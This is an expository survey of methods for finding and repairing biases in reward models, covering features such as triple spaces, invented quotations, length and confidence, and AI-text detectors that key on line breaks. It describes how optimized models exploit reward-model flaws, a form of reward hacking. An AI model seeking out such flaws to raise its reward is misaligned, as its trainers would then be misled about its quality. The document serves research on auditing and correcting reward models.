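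The same difference appeared in the language models from which the reward models were built. Llama 3.2 3B gave agency words a higher rank by probability than Gemma 2 2B did, both before and after instruction tuning. To find the largest differences without a word list, the team treated the gap between two language models as a reward model in its own right. In theory, training a model π₁ on a reward r produces a model π₂ whose probabilities are proportional to π₁ exp(βr), where β sets how strongly the reward counts. Solving for the reward gives

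r(x, y) = (1/β) log [π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)] + c(x),

where c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt. This is the reward that would turn one model into the other.

The raw ratio exaggerates differences on tokens that neither model would produce. A token whose probability rises from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁸ has a log ratio of 9.2, while one rising from 0.1 to 0.6 has a log ratio of 1.8. The team therefore multiplied the log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models, which reduces the first figure to almost nothing and the second to 0.63. To test this measure, they fine-tuned Gemma to favour ten words about authority, and the measure recovered those words better than the alternatives they tried. For the change from Gemma to Llama, the highest-scoring answer to the "greatest thing" question was "Freedom" and the lowest, apart from a Markdown symbol, was "Love".

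Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed, and stopped changing about a third of the way through training. In runs with different amounts of data, roughly 100,000 pairs were enough to mitigate the gap. But reward models built on Qwen, a third family of language models, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. A gap also remained between two reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. That group's method preserves the base model's ability to generate text and may preserve its biases too. The two models in the table above come from the same group's family of reward models, so their contrast may be unusually strong.

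This makes it harder to tell whether an optimized change reveals a pattern in the data or an accident of the network. A preference for "freedom" may be absent from the preference data and still appear in every reward model trained from the same base. Retraining with a new random seed wouldn't show that the bias was inherited, because the retrained models would inherit it too. To show that, an auditor would have to train from a different base model.

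### Using the reward model to find its own failures

One-word answers leave out most of what a reward model has to judge. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for full responses that it scores wrongly. As with any search for errors, they need to know the right verdict on text that the optimizer has just produced. Their solution is to start with a language model that already writes the kind of response people prefer:

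1. The language model proposes its five most likely next tokens.
2. The search picks the token that gives the unfinished response a low reward, while also taking into account how likely the token was.
3. These steps repeat until the response is complete.
4. The result counts as a failure if it scores below the response that people rejected, r(x, y₊′) < r(x, y₋), where y₊′ is the new response.

One way to search for bad responses with high scores is to steer a language model trained on reversed preferences towards a high reward. Reward models normally score complete responses, so their scores for unfinished ones are only a rough guide.

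Pathmanathan and Huang tried this search on reward models trained with two datasets about helpful and harmless answers. It found failures among preferred responses more effectively than random rewording or asking a language model to change a named attribute, but those simpler methods did about as well among rejected responses. When the search considered ten or more tokens at each step, it found more failures among rejected responses, but the text was less readable.

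In one published failure, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The preferred answer in the dataset suggests glitter or confetti and scores 3.23, and the rejected answer suggests dirt or cat litter and scores 0.73. The search produced a long, apologetic refusal, which scored −3.56. Pathmanathan and Huang label this a "verbose response", but it also contains garbled words such as "repleaos", describes the prank as possibly harmful or illegal, and refuses where both original answers helped. Any of these could explain the low score, and this example alone doesn't show which did. The score may not even be wrong, since many people would prefer the glitter suggestion to a refusal.

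Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that their method finds examples of failures but "not the reasons for the failures", which would require analyzing the collected examples further. They use the failures mainly to retrain the reward model, and report that this makes it 35–45% more robust on average.

For that evaluation, they tested four named changes: extra wordiness, capital letters on harmful words, repetition and misspelling. In one example, a wordy rewrite lowered the score of a preferred answer from 4.63 to −15.44. But the published text shows that the rewrite also padded the user's question, so the two scores aren't comparable, and the answer's wordiness alone may not explain the drop.

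### Searching for a description

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, search directly for a cue that people can name. Each candidate is a short description, such as "Triple spaces between words". To test one, a language model rewrites responses so that they fit the description but change as little as possible otherwise. The bias strength of the reward model R for attribute A is the average difference in reward,

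R(A) = E[R(x, y with A) − R(x, y without A)],

taken over prompts x and responses y. On its own, this would mostly turn up good qualities, since a reward model is supposed to give higher scores to better answers. The search therefore has a second objective. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the same pairs, and J(A) is the share of comparisons won by the version with the attribute, counting ties as half. An attribute is a bias if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5.

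The search starts with responses from six open language models to prompts on a single topic. Another language model looks at several responses to the same prompt, along with their scores, and proposes features that might explain the differences. Wang and colleagues don't tell it that they are looking for biases, and they reverse the scores, so the features it thinks of as faults are ones that appear in highly rewarded responses. The following loop then runs five times in the main experiments:

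1. Rewrite a batch of responses to fit each description, and measure R(A) and J(A).
2. Drop some of the descriptions with the lowest R(A) and some with the highest J(A).
3. Of the rest, keep those nearest the Pareto frontier, meaning that few or no others do better on both objectives.
4. Ask a language model for four variations of each survivor, and test these in the next round.

Wang and colleagues used one language model for all the rewriting during the search. They then validated the surviving descriptions on new prompts with three rewriters from different companies, since a side effect peculiar to one rewriter is unlikely to appear in all three. They removed duplicates and anything that people wouldn't consider undesirable, and ran a final test on prompts they had not yet used. A bias passed if it was statistically significant with at least two of the three rewriters, after a correction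 for the number of candidates.

They applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model then ranked first on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. As a preliminary check, they measured seven style features studied in earlier work. On a broad mix of prompts, bold text raised the reward by 0.39 on average, and lists made almost no difference (0.02). On requests for how-to guides, bold text raised it by 1.04 and lists by 2.30. Whether this model relies on lists therefore depends on what users ask, and an audit that used only the broad mix would have missed the effect.

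The full search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidates, which came from seven of the topics. Ten candidates held up in the final test for both the reward model and the judge. The last column of the table shows how many of the sampled responses had each feature before any rewriting.

| Feature that raised the reward | Topic of the prompts | Already present |
|---|---|---|
| Unsourced quotation from a named official or agency | Made-up events | 1.6% |
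| Brief explanations of terms in brackets | The AI's consciousness | 5.5% |
| Claim to "continuously learn" | The AI's consciousness | 10.2% |
| Opening claim to be objective and unbiased | Political opinions | 0.4% |
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | 0.0% |
| Praise for vigilance as responsible scepticism | Conspiracy theories | 33.1% |
| Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | 6.0% |
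| Encouragement to gather evidence | Conspiracy theories | 16.5% |
| Checklist for reporting the behaviour | Help with unethical behaviour | 0.0% |
| Common mistakes that lead to discovery | Help with unethical behaviour | 5.5% |

Praise for vigilance already appeared in a third of the responses to conspiracy theorists, so it could affect many ordinary comparisons. Triple spaces never appeared, so although they change the reward model's scores, they would seldom affect a comparison between responses a language model had written normally.

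### How the search reached triple spaces

Few auditors would have thought to test triple spaces, and the search reached them indirectly. One sampled response happened to contain a typo, which prompted a description about spelling mistakes. The table shows the later descriptions derived from that one.

| Step | Description | Average change in reward | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
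| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 3% |

Both the reward model and the judge marked down the changes in the first two descriptions, so these weren't biases. They probably survived because the judge's verdict was so one-sided that they stayed near the frontier. A search that kept only descriptions with a positive effect on reward would have dropped this line of descriptions before it reached spacing. Each step used a different batch of prompts, so the fall from 0.91 to 0.41 doesn't show that triple spaces have a weaker effect than extra spacing in general.

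Wang and colleagues also checked whether repeated rounds helped by comparing searches of five rounds, three rounds and one large round, testing 320 descriptions in each. The five-round search did best and the single-round search worst, but they ran each version only once.

### When the description is too narrow

One bias described in the search involves a brief, unsourced quotation from a named official or agency. In one example, a user asks whether a newspaper corrected a poll, and the assistant originally replies that it can't provide information about specific articles. The rewritten response adds that the paper's editor-in-chief, "Jane Doe", said "That's false."

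Wang and colleagues suspected that quotations were one instance of a wider preference, so they wrote a broader description themselves, covering any specific, subtly false detail about the made-up event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, which in the Bradley-Terry model corresponds to a 93% chance that a person would prefer the response. The judge chose the version with the added details only 15.6% of the time. An auditor who took the search's wording literally might have penalized fake quotations and left the reward for other invented details in place.

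Even the broader description may be too narrow, because the model might score almost any additional content above a bare refusal. That would partly explain why quotations, reporting checklists and advice about distress all raise the reward. Many of the published originals are bare refusals, and several of the biases consist of adding a sentence to them. For example, "I can't help with that" grows from 5 words to 18 when the rewrite adds advice to consider seeing a mental health professional if the topic is distressing. The rewriters were told to keep the length about the same, but that is hardly possible with a five-word response.

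A placebo edit that added a neutral sentence of the same length would test this. The paper's quality checks can't, because they test whether the rewrite has the attribute, whether it makes unnecessary changes and whether the three rewriters give similar results. A sentence added to express the attribute passes all of these, whichever rewriter adds it. Wang and colleagues also saved money by comparing each rewrite with the untouched original, so any side effect of rewriting is counted as part of the attribute's effect. Rewriting doesn't always raise the reward, though, since adding emojis lowered it by 2.20 on the broad mix of prompts.

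Other researchers go from individual comparisons to explanations. For example, He and colleagues use RewardExplainer, a model trained to explain a reward model's preferences, to choose data for repairing that reward model.

### How many biases the search misses

Nobody has a complete list of Skywork-V2-8B's biases, so Wang and colleagues estimated the miss rate by adding known biases to a reward model. They chose three features that a simple program can detect: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headers, and lists. They used two copies of one reward model in place of a reward model and a separate judge. Whenever the feature was present, they raised the first copy's score by a fixed amount b and lowered the second copy's by b. They also added random noise to both scores to represent the influence of everything else in a response.

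The language model that proposes the initial descriptions often named the planted feature even when the noise was much larger than b. Recall depended more on how many of the sampled responses had the feature, and it fell when the feature was rare or nearly universal. Each condition had only ten trials, so the estimates are rough. For example, if the model had named the feature in eight of the ten, the 95% confidence interval would be 49% to 94%.

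Wang and colleagues conclude that they probably haven't missed any obvious and pervasive bias. The test supports this conclusion for features as familiar as lists and headers, but it provides little evidence about unusual ones and covers only the first step of the method. That step couldn't have proposed triple spaces because they were absent from the sampled responses. Whether later rounds find such a feature may depend on luck, such as a stray typo.

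For the same reason, the 13 topics that produced no candidates aren't necessarily free of bias. Ravuru and Srivastava met a similar problem when they ran the first stages of UNMASK on RewardBench 2's preference data, without testing any reward model. In the safety section, apologetic refusals were associated with the preferred response, with an odds ratio of 161. In the section on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns was significant. They couldn't tell whether that section has no surface patterns or has patterns that their programs can't express.

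### Dependence on the judge

The two objectives together find features on which the reward model and the judge disagree. If both favour the same flaw, J(A) rises above 0.5 and the search discards it. This could easily happen, because an LLM judge and a reward model may have learned from similar text and human preferences. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues measured suspected biases directly in five strong reward models and found continuing problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. If the judge also favoured confident answers, the search would miss that bias however many rounds it ran.

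The judge can also be wrong when the reward model is right. For example, some people would welcome advice to see a professional if a conspiracy theory is causing distress, or a checklist for reporting unethical behaviour. Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little as long as it is capable, and they publish randomly chosen pairs so that readers can see for themselves. Their manual check removes features that the judge wrongly marked down, but it misses those that the judge wrongly approved. To find these, people would have to rate a sample of the features that raised the reward and that the judge favoured.

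A language model may not pick up a confirmed bias in the reward model used to train it. Wang and colleagues point out that text with some of these features is very unlike what the language model normally writes, so it might never appear in training. Cues in the prompt don't depend on what the model writes, because users supply them. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made language models' responses vary more between prompts that differed only in irrelevant demographic details. The study attributes this partly to the reward model, whose scores also changed with those details.

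## Do explanations and repairs confirm what reward models rely on?

A search of a reward model produces a description of a feature that seems to raise the score, such as lists or unsourced quotations. The description should predict the model's verdicts on new responses. If the feature is also a shortcut, making the model ignore it should correct some of its mistakes. Researchers have tried both tests, but a wrong or incomplete description can pass either one.

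### Editing responses along fixed attributes

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) explained why a reward model preferred one response to another using a fixed list of fifteen attributes, including correctness, harmlessness, assertiveness and verbosity. GPT-4o found the words relevant to an attribute and edited around them to make the winning response worse on that attribute or the losing response better. An edit that doesn't reverse the preference is called a "semifactual" and suggests that the attribute mattered less to this verdict.

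They tested three small reward models. On two datasets of short answers, the fifteen edits included reversals in both directions (making the winner lose and making the loser win) for 69% and 80% of comparisons. On a dataset of much longer responses, the figure was 33%. Polyjuice and unguided rewriting by GPT-4o never exceeded 26%, mostly because they rarely improved a losing response enough to make it win.

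An attribute's preference flip rate is the share of comparisons that reverse when that attribute is edited. Jiang and colleagues could partly check these rates because they knew that only one of the three models had trained on a particular dataset about harmless answers. As one would expect, that model's preferences on the dataset were most sensitive to harmlessness, neutrality, sensitivity and whether the response avoided the question.

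The method can also distinguish between two models that give the same verdict. One prompt was a question about a phone number. One response declined to give private information, and the other tried to find details about the owner. Two of the reward models preferred the response that declined. The first model's preference flipped when GPT-4o made that response less appropriate, relevant or assertive, among other changes. The second model's preference flipped only for the edits to sensitivity and informativeness. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model had a more trustworthy basis for its preference.

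As with a detector's threshold, whether the verdict flips also depends on the starting margin, so a reward model with wide margins will look insensitive to everything. Measuring the change in score avoids this, but the rewriter's unintended changes then matter more, because even a small one shifts the average.

### Rewriting twice to cancel side effects

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much an attribute of a response changes its reward on average. A language model rewrites the response to change the attribute, then rewrites the result to change it back. The method compares the rewards of the two rewrites and ignores the original's.

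They tested this on film reviews, using an attribute that a reward model should ignore: whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos to 30% of the words, but only in reviews that started with a vowel. GPT-4o corrected the typos even though it was told to change only the opening. The table shows the rewards for two of the reviews.

| Original review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
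|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

In the first row, the original and the second rewrite start with a vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, so the vowel seems to lower the score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, because neither has typos. In the second row, only the first rewrite starts with a vowel. The single-rewrite estimate is −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0, and the double-rewrite estimate is −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1. Averaged over the two reviews, the apparent effect of the vowel is −1.0 with single rewrites and −0.05 with double rewrites.

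The same thing happened in the full dataset. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

RATE provably gives the right average effect under two assumptions. The side effects of a rewrite must not depend on its direction, and they must add to the reward separately from the attribute. The first assumption fails for some of the biases in the previous section, where a rewrite added advice about mental health to a short refusal. Suppose that the advice is worth 0.2 points, the extra length 0.6 and tidier wording 0.3. A single rewrite then gives an effect of 1.1. A second rewrite removes the advice and its extra words but keeps the tidier wording, so RATE, which compares the two rewrites, gives 0.8. This is still four times the true effect, so RATE doesn't replace a placebo edit.

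Reber and colleagues also applied RATE to a reward model that NCSOFT developed to remove several biases of an earlier model, FsfairX, including a preference for length. Comparing the average rewards of long and short responses suggested a large reduction in this preference. RATE estimated a smaller reduction, and its results suggested that the repair may have introduced a penalty for complexity. Part of the apparent reduction in length bias may have come from other differences between the long and short responses.

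### Training an explainer on the claims that pass

Jiang's list covers only fifteen attributes, and each new comparison requires a new round of edits. RewardExplainer, which He and colleagues published in September 2026, is a language model that reads two responses, is told which one scored higher, and writes its own claims about why. They train it on the results of edits:

1. GPT-4o writes explanations for 4,825 pairs of responses, and a smaller language model learns to imitate them.
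2. The smaller model proposes several claims for each of 4,000 further pairs.
3. Another language model keeps the claims that describe a behaviour clearly present in the higher-scoring response and absent or weaker in the lower-scoring one. It also marks short phrases that show the behaviour.
4. An editing model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
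5. The reward model scores both edited responses.
6. The explainer trains on sets of claims that passed both tests, paired with equally large sets that didn't, so that it becomes more likely to write claims of the first kind.

Write y_H and y_L for the higher- and lower-scoring responses. A claim m passes both tests if

r(x, y_L with m added) > r(x, y_L) and r(x, y_H with m removed) < r(x, y_H).

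The table gives results for FsfairX on 300 new pairs, with three claims per pair. The explainer is built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

| Source of the claims | Passed when added | Passed when removed | Passed both | Preference predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues' fixed attributes | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% | 74.6% |
| RewardExplainer before step 6 | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% | 73.6% |
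| RewardExplainer after step 6 | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% | 91.6% |

Feedback from the reward model clearly helps, and the gain held across three training seeds on another reward model. But about half the claims still fail, and the best two-way pass rates on the other two reward models were lower, at 41.4% and 45.3%. Some failures may be weak evidence about the reward model, because claims that the editor couldn't test probably count as failures. The percentages fit a total of 900 claims, which is every claim written.

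Passing is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If an edit moved the reward up or down at random, it would pass each test half the time and both tests a quarter of the time. He and colleagues made random edits when they compared rewriting methods, but they graded only the quality of those edits. Measuring the edits' effect on the reward would have provided a baseline for the pass rates.

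Some edits improve the answer in ways the claim doesn't mention. One claim was that the reward model favours answering the question directly before giving context. The question was why cattle can fly, and the lower-scoring response confusingly described cattle as having "wings or the ability to fly". When the editor began the response with "No—cattle cannot fly", the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. The reward model may have favoured the directness or the clear correction. The removal test is more informative here, because the edited response still said that cattle can't fly, only later. Its score fell from 7.06 to 5.75.

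The 91.6% in the last column is how often a language model, given a claim and both responses, picks the higher-scoring response as the better fit for the claim. RewardExplainer had access to which response had won when it wrote the claim, so the figure doesn't measure how well claims predict new verdicts. "Uses more commas" would count as a correct prediction whenever the winner had more commas, even if the reward model ignored them. Testing prediction would require applying each claim to pairs that weren't used to write it.

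He and colleagues also combined claims from 100 pairs into fifteen general preferences of RM-Mistral-7B, another reward model. One is for plain answers with little digression, and another is for answers that go beyond the question with background and wider implications. The model may have both preferences, but on different prompts. Without knowing when each applies, nobody could use the list to predict which of two answers the model would prefer.

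### Turning a reward model into a rubric

OpenAI's method, ARGO, does predict verdicts on new pairs. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, search for a written rubric that makes an LLM judge agree with the reward model. For each pair of responses, let p be the reward model's probability that the first is better, and q the judge's probability when it follows the rubric. The search minimizes the average of

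KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

This is zero when the two agree exactly, and 0.23 when the reward model gives 90% and the judge 60%. A language model writes candidate rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to write ones that score well. After each round, the instructions for writing rubrics also change to reflect what worked.

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The rubric for the first ranks concrete results such as code or lists above accuracy, describing them as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favours a confident tone and accepting the user's premise. The rubric for the second prefers short refusals and penalizes invented details. A third reward model compares the appearance of web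 pages. Its rubric gives layout more weight than function, and the model did prefer a better-looking page with broken buttons.

The rubrics for the first model reached about 76% accuracy on held-out comparisons. Rubrics trained on the users' own choices reached about 64%, probably because those choices are noisier than the reward model's scores. A capable judge would agree with the reward model fairly often even without a rubric, so the written criteria account for only part of the 76%.

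Agreement between a rubric and a reward model also doesn't show that they use the same criteria. If confident answers tend to be longer, a rubric that rewards confidence will partly agree with a reward model that rewards length. Some of a rubric's wording may also reflect what is easy for the judge to apply. For the expert population, early rubrics contained elaborate caps and overrides, and accuracy rose as simpler scoring replaced them, although the reward model hadn't changed. An auditor can treat each line of a rubric as a candidate cue and test it with edited responses. Sodhi and colleagues say it is unclear whether deleting an unwanted criterion would remove the corresponding behaviour from models trained on the edited rubric.

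### Removing a cue from the reward model

The other kind of test is to stop the reward model from using the suspected cue. Fein and colleagues do this without retraining. They build a direction p as for a steering vector, from the reward model's final internal states for texts with and without a feature, and scale it to length 1. They then remove the part of every state h that lies along p:

h′ = h − α (p · h) p,

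where α is usually 1. If the reward is a linear function of the state, r = w · h + b, this is the same as replacing the weights w with

w′ = w − α (w · p) p.

The repair can therefore change the score only if the weights already have a component along p. If the score changes, the reward depends on something along p, though not necessarily on the feature used to find p.

To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues compared short and padded versions of correct answers to school maths problems. An older reward model based on DeBERTa favoured the padded answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long right one. Removing the length direction reduced both biases. When the reward models then picked the best of 64 answers to new maths questions, the average correlation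 between reward and length among answers to the same question fell from 0.076 to 0.007 in absolute size, and accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

The method also reduced the penalty for phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" and, in three of the models, the preference for answers in certain positions in a list. But the results depended on the strength of the repair, α. In one model based on Qwen, the correlation between the confidence it favoured and whether it had picked the right answer rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1, then fell to about zero at α = 1.5. In a model based on Llama, the correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.13 at α = 1. The direction evidently contained useful information about confidence as well as the bias.

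This treatment didn't work well for sycophancy. On questions that the reward models otherwise got right, they still favoured a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. The models' sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models also looked too complex for a single direction to capture. The failure to repair sycophancy doesn't refute the diagnosis, because changing the user's suggestion had already shown that the verdicts depend on it.

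Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, make the same kind of edit to the weights but choose the direction differently. They train an encoder with one output for each named attribute, such as length, confidence or sycophancy. For each attribute, they find the direction in which the reward model's states vary with that output, and choose how far to edit the weights along it. On a new dataset, BiasReducer selects edits without using data on which responses people preferred, based on how strongly the reward varies with each attribute and how much each edit changes the scores.

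The table gives accuracy averaged over five reward models. RRM is the better of two retraining methods that they used for comparison.

| Benchmark | Original | Retrained with RRM | Edited with BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

The models improve most on comparisons where style conflicts with what people preferred, but even there they do no better than guessing. Training Qwen3-4B with an original reward model lengthened its average answer from 274 to 331 words, while training with the edited version lengthened it to 285. A separate judge rated the answers from training with the edited version slightly higher for quality and less sycophantic.

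One comparison makes these repairs harder to use as evidence. Editing along the direction that the encoder's own decoder has for each attribute improved accuracy by only 0.4 to 0.6 points on the three benchmarks, while a single edit per dataset along the direction that Liu and colleagues use improved it by 6.0 to 15.7 points. Their direction includes everything that tends to vary with the attribute. If long answers in the data are also confident, the "length" edit will remove some of the reward for confidence too, and its success won't show whether length or confidence caused the errors.

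### When training moves to another cue

A repair can also remove the intended cue and still leave the language model trained on the reward no better. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, describe how this happens. Let Φ be a list of measurable features, such as length and confidence. They define a reward model's linear reliance on these features as the weights in the best linear approximation of its reward,

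g = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E[Φr],

averaged over a fixed set of audit responses. The standard repair for feature i subtracts its estimated contribution:

r′ = r − gᵢφᵢ.

On the audit responses, the weight on feature i is now exactly zero and the other weights haven't changed, so the repair always looks clean there. But a language model trained on r′ produces different responses, and in those responses the features may be related differently. Lamparth and colleagues therefore compare a language model trained on the repaired reward with one trained on the original, and classify the repair by what differs:

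| True quality of the responses | Other unwanted features unchanged | Another unwanted feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Removing the reward for one cue can make training increase another cue more, even if the second cue's weight hasn't changed. For example, suppose the reward is a × length + b × confidence, and training multiplies the probability of each response by e^reward, then rescales. If both features are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation ρ in the starting model's responses, training raises average length by a + ρb and average confidence by b + ρa. Let a = b = 1, and let the repair set a to 0. If ρ = 0, confidence rises by 1 with or without the repair. If ρ = −0.5, so that longer answers tend to be less confident, confidence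 rises by 0.5 without the repair and by 1 with it, because the reward for length no longer lowers confidence.

A repair's outcome depends on the starting model, which an audit of fixed responses doesn't include. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this by constructing four cases with the same audit data, reward model, repair and true reward, but different starting models. The outcomes are a success, a contaminated success, a substitution and an overcorrection. No score computed from the audit data can distinguish them, even if it uses the true reward. They also prove that measuring true quality and the other features in the trained models' responses is enough to tell these outcomes apart.

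In their main experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a strong reward model and subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens, with four runs at each value of λ. Raising λ from 0 to 8 had these effects:

| Measurement | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
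| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same, and sycophancy didn't change significantly. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the harm.

It is less clear that the move towards confidence caused the loss of accuracy. Confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, and pressure to be brief could hurt factual answers directly. The penalty was also a fixed amount rather than an estimate of how much this reward model favours length, so it may have overcorrected. The experiment shows that a length penalty can shorten answers as intended and still do serious damage that a check on length alone would miss.

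The team also re-tested a published correction for length. Across all prompts together, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models all favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before. This is the correlation that matters, because training and best-of-N selection compare answers to the same prompt. On maths questions, one corrected model's choices were 3.6 points less accurate.

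Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on repairing such biases. None reported enough to establish a clean success. Twelve found that the resulting responses improved, but didn't track the other unwanted features. Liu and colleagues' later tests of BiasReducer measured quality, verbosity and sycophancy after training, but not confidence, the cue that grew in the length-penalty experiment.

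### Whether a successful repair proves the diagnosis

Some repairs work even though nobody has identified what the model relies on. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a language model list the qualities of a good answer, then write better and worse versions of answers for each quality. They also matched pairs of answers with unrelated questions and labelled each pair a tie, so that the reward model would learn to ignore differences irrelevant to the question. This improved average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, although nobody had identified a specific shortcut. Normalizing text before training a detector can likewise remove cues that nobody has shown the detector uses.

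He and colleagues used RewardExplainer's claims to repair three reward models. They kept claims that the reward model favored features such as padding or polished wording, if those claims passed both tests on pairs where the model disagreed with people. GPT-4o added these features to responses that people had rejected, and the team trained the reward model to rank the edited responses below the preferred ones. Because extra training alone can help, they also trained another copy on the same amount of ordinary preference data as a control.

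For FsfairX, accuracy on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 77.8% with the targeted data, but the control reached 74.8%, so the targeted examples account for about 3 of the 7.6 points gained there and about 5.3 of the 7.8 points gained on JudgeBiasBench. For the Skywork model, which started out stronger, the advantage over the control was less than half a point on both benchmarks.

Even the advantage over ordinary data doesn't show that the claims were correct. Training on rejected responses with added padding might teach a reward model to resist padding whether or not it had favoured padding before. It might also teach the model to rely more on content in general. To support a diagnosis, a repair should improve verdicts on pairs that differ in the named cue and leave verdicts on other pairs mostly unchanged. It should also do this better than an equally large repair aimed at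 a different cue.

He and colleagues could run such a control with claims they already have, because many claims fail their method's tests. They could repair one copy of a reward model with claims that passed and another with claims that the editor could test but that failed. If both copies improved by the same amount, the repair's success would not support the claims that passed.

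## What do AI-text detectors rely on?

Editing a response to test a reward model may also make the response better or worse, so a change in the response's score is hard to interpret. An auditor can avoid this problem with AI-text detectors by changing where a document's lines break and keeping the words the same. This doesn't change who wrote the document, so it shouldn't change the verdict. Changing the line breaks reversed roughly half of one public detector's correct verdicts on machine-written abstracts.

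### What each kind of detector is meant to measure

Stylometric detectors use features that people can define and count, such as average word length, punctuation and variety of vocabulary. A simple classifier combines these into a score, which is meant to reflect differences between human and AI writing habits.

Likelihood detectors are based on the assumption that machine text is more predictable to a language model than human text. The simplest ones score a text by the average log-probability of its tokens. Fast-DetectGPT compares the log-probability of the actual tokens with the average for tokens sampled from the model at the same positions, which adjusts for passages where any token would be hard to predict. Binoculars makes a similar comparison using two language models.

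When developers fine-tune a language model as a classifier, they don't specify which signal it should use. They hope that training will find subtle differences in wording, but training rewards anything that separates the labelled documents, including accidental differences in how the documents were compiled.

The three families seem to capture partly different evidence. *NOTAI.AI* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers on each kind of signal and on all three together, using documents from the RAID benchmark. F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of machine documents caught, was 0.917 for style features, 0.906 for the score of a fine-tuned detector, 0.887 for likelihood and 0.969 for the combination. Flagging every document would have scored 0.799.

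### Line breaks in scientific abstracts

Voznyuk and Grabovoy examined ten collections of scientific documents from six benchmarks. They first tested how well a classifier could tell human text from machine text without using the words. Their logistic regression used 27 surface features, including document length and the rates of punctuation, capital letters and line breaks. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the human and machine classes, was between 0.833 and 0.997.

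The highest scores, 0.951 to 0.997, came from three collections of arXiv abstracts. The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, with a median line length of 76 characters. The machine abstracts came straight from a language model's API, often as one long block, with a median line length of about 480 characters. In two of the collections, every human abstract contained a double space, compared with about 2% of the machine abstracts. Checking for a double space would classify one of these two collections with 99% accuracy.

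Four formatting features (line breaks, runs of spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes) separated human from AI text with an AUROC of 0.943 to 0.997 on the arXiv collections. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave all documents the same formatting, the full regression's macro-F1 fell to 0.729–0.752. The three collections aren't independent evidence, because the later ones reuse human texts from the earlier ones.

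A detector can use line breaks as a cue only if its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens before the language model processes it, keeps them. The tokenizer of DeBERTa, a widely used language model, discards line breaks and repeated spaces, while RoBERTa's keeps them. After fine-tuning on the arXiv collections, RoBERTa scored 0.995 to 0.997 and DeBERTa only 0.687 to 0.773. Much of RoBERTa's advantage probably came from having access to the line breaks rather than from being better at recognizing machine writing.

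### Changing the layout and nothing else

To find out whether an existing detector relies on layout, Voznyuk and Grabovoy edit its input:

1. Measure the typical layout of the human documents in a collection, including line lengths, double spaces, curly quotation marks and dashes. Do the same for the machine documents.
2. Take a machine document and remove its formatting.
3. Apply the human layout. This version is the format counterfactual.
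4. Apply the machine layout to the same document instead. This version is the placebo edit.
5. Check by program that the letters and digits in both versions are identical to the original's.

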